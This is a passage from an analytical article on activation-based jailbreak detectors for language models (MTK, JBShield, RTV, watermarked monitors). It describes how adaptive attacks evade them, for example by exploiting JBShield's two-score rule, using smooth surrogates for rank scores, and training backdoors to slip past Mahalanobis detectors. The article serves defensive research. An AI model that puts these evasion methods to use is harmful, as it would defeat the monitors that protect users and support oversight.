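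The table also shows only the version of each attack that jailbroke the model most often, which may not be the one that evaded detection best. Across all 27 versions of the attack on MTK, the estimated share of attempts that both jailbroke the model and escaped detection never exceeded 19%. In one version, MTK caught only 29% of the attacks, but just 21% of the attempts jailbroke the model. So attackers could evade MTK, but had trouble doing so while keeping the jailbreak effective.

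### Why MTK's result needs caution

Zhang and colleagues designed both MTK and the attacks on it, and may have missed a better attack. Attackers often use gradients, which show how small changes would affect a detector's score. But MTK uses ranks, which a small change in an activation usually leaves unchanged, so the gradient is no help. The attacks had to target a smooth substitute for MTK's score instead. This makes MTK harder to attack, but may have little to do with how well it separates jailbreaks from benign prompts.

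Earlier research on image classifiers shows that a defence can seem stronger than it is. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten methods for detecting images altered to fool a classifier, and bypassed all ten. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradients being unhelpful to an attacker. Attacks that used approximations completely defeated six of the seven and partly defeated the other.

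One of MTK's results seems to raise a similar concern. In one family of attacks on MTK, more pressure to resemble benign prompts raised the detection rate from 75% to 100%, when it should have made the attacks harder to detect. It also almost entirely stopped the jailbreaks from working, which suggests that the attackers' search failed more than that the detector is strong. Zhang and colleagues accept that a future attack might keep a jailbreak's activations among benign ones at every layer.

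Attacks have also evaded activation monitors in language models. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey and colleagues (2024) bypassed a range of these monitors, including out-of-distribution detectors. Attackers can also prepare for evasion during training, as Keenan and colleagues did when they trained a backdoor to evade a Mahalanobis detector.

Even if the 17% figure is accurate, it measures how many attempts an attacker needs more than how well users are protected. An attacker with a copy of the model and the detector can test prompts in private and send only those that pass. If each attempt independently has a 17% chance of working, there is an 84% chance that at least one of ten will work.

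### JBShield, broken and rebuilt

JBShield computes two scores from a prompt's last-token activations, one for toxic content and one for signs of a jailbreak. It flags the prompt only when both scores exceed their thresholds. The JBShield paper reports that adapted GCG attacks never succeeded against this defense on Llama 3 8B.

Derya and Sunar's *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) built a stronger adaptive attack. Across five set-ups, an average of 46% of its prompts drew a harmful answer and escaped detection, with 53% doing so in the best set-up. Recalibrating JBShield with 10 to 50 examples of each kind left the attack's success rate between 44% and 64%.

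The rule that combined the scores was the main weakness. Nearly every attack had a toxicity score below the threshold, but every one had a jailbreak score above it. A rule that required only one high score would have flagged them all. It would probably have raised more false alarms, and the attacker would have adapted to that rule instead.

The replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), uses the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. RTV measures how closely the activations of the last five tokens align with this direction at three layers, which gives 15 numbers per prompt. It fits one Gaussian to 100 harmless prompts and another to 100 openly harmful ones, then scores a new prompt by its Mahalanobis distance from the nearer group. It flags only prompts that are far from both groups, so it relies on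 the model to refuse openly harmful requests.

Fitting RTV requires harmful prompts but no jailbreaks. At a 5% false alarm rate, it caught all 164 attack prompts made to beat JBShield, and at 1% it caught 81% of them. It also caught every prompt from five of nine ordinary jailbreak methods. Its weakest result was 58% on PAIR, which uses a language model to write fluent jailbreaks. Derya and Sunar explain that PAIR's prompts produce activations close to those of harmless prompts.

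An attacker with full knowledge of RTV succeeded in 7% of attempts. The average attempt took 13 times as many steps as the average attack on JBShield. Counting the steps spent on failures, each success took roughly 100 times as many. But getting past RTV was fairly easy for some requests, since successful attempts averaged only 181 steps, about 4.6 times as many as the average attack on JBShield.

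Derya and Sunar think RTV is hard to evade because suppressing refusal changes the same measurements that the attacker needs to look harmless. This conflict is a promising principle for a detector, but the test may not support it. The formula they print for the adaptive attack doesn't match their description and, as written, rewards prompts for looking less like harmless ones. If the experiments used that formula, the conflict could come from the attack's design, and the 7% figure could greatly understate the risk. They also tested only one model, and only attacks that add text to a prompt.

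### What raises the attacker's cost

Several measurements of the same input can help, but a large number of them isn't enough. HiddenDetect reads several layers but caught almost none of the adapted attacks. It adds the layers' results into one score, so a low value at one layer can offset a high value at another. Derya and Sunar point out that a Mahalanobis detector on raw activations uses thousands of numbers, and attackers have still bypassed such detectors. MTK and RTV, which look for unusual patterns across layers, have the best results here against adaptive attacks, but both results come from the detectors' own designers.

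A secret can also help if the attacker can't reconstruct it. In *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model so that its activations align with a secret random direction when it gives a harmful answer. The monitor measures this alignment. The method is supervised because the fine-tuning uses labelled harmful and harmless answers.

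The attackers knew everything except the secret direction, and practised on monitors they had built themselves. At a 1% false alarm rate, 37% of the harmful answers they obtained escaped the secret monitor, while 93% escaped an ordinary supervised probe. An attacker who trains a new probe finds much the same direction as the defender, so an attack that works against the attacker's probe usually works against the defender's too.

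The secret monitor missed more of the harmful answers, 68% rather than 37%, when the attackers used the same jailbreak method without practising on a monitor. A well-informed attacker would therefore skip the practice. Keeping the monitor secret removed the advantage of practising, but the monitor still missed most of the harmful answers. Fine-tuning also lowered scores on mathematics and coding tests by about one to two percentage points.

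With a one-class method, the obvious thing for a defender to keep secret is the set of benign examples, or the reference bank in MTK's case. Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the detector, so their tests don't show how much hiding the bank would help. It might not help much, because an attacker who collects similar everyday prompts may get activations with a mean and covariance close to the defender's, just as a newly trained probe finds much the same direction as the original. A random choice that the attacker can't infer from public data would be a better secret.

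Limiting queries is a plausible defense, but these studies didn't test it. Aremu and colleagues let attackers query the model without limit but never gave them the monitor's verdicts. An attacker can learn those verdicts one at a time from a service that blocks flagged requests, but learns much less from one that only records them for later review.

Suppose an attacker matched the success rates of the attack on MTK with Llama 2 but couldn't test prompts in advance. If the service closed an account at its first flagged request, the attacker would have about an 18% chance of succeeding before losing the account. But at a 5% false alarm rate, the same rule would close 64% of ordinary users' accounts within their first 20 requests.
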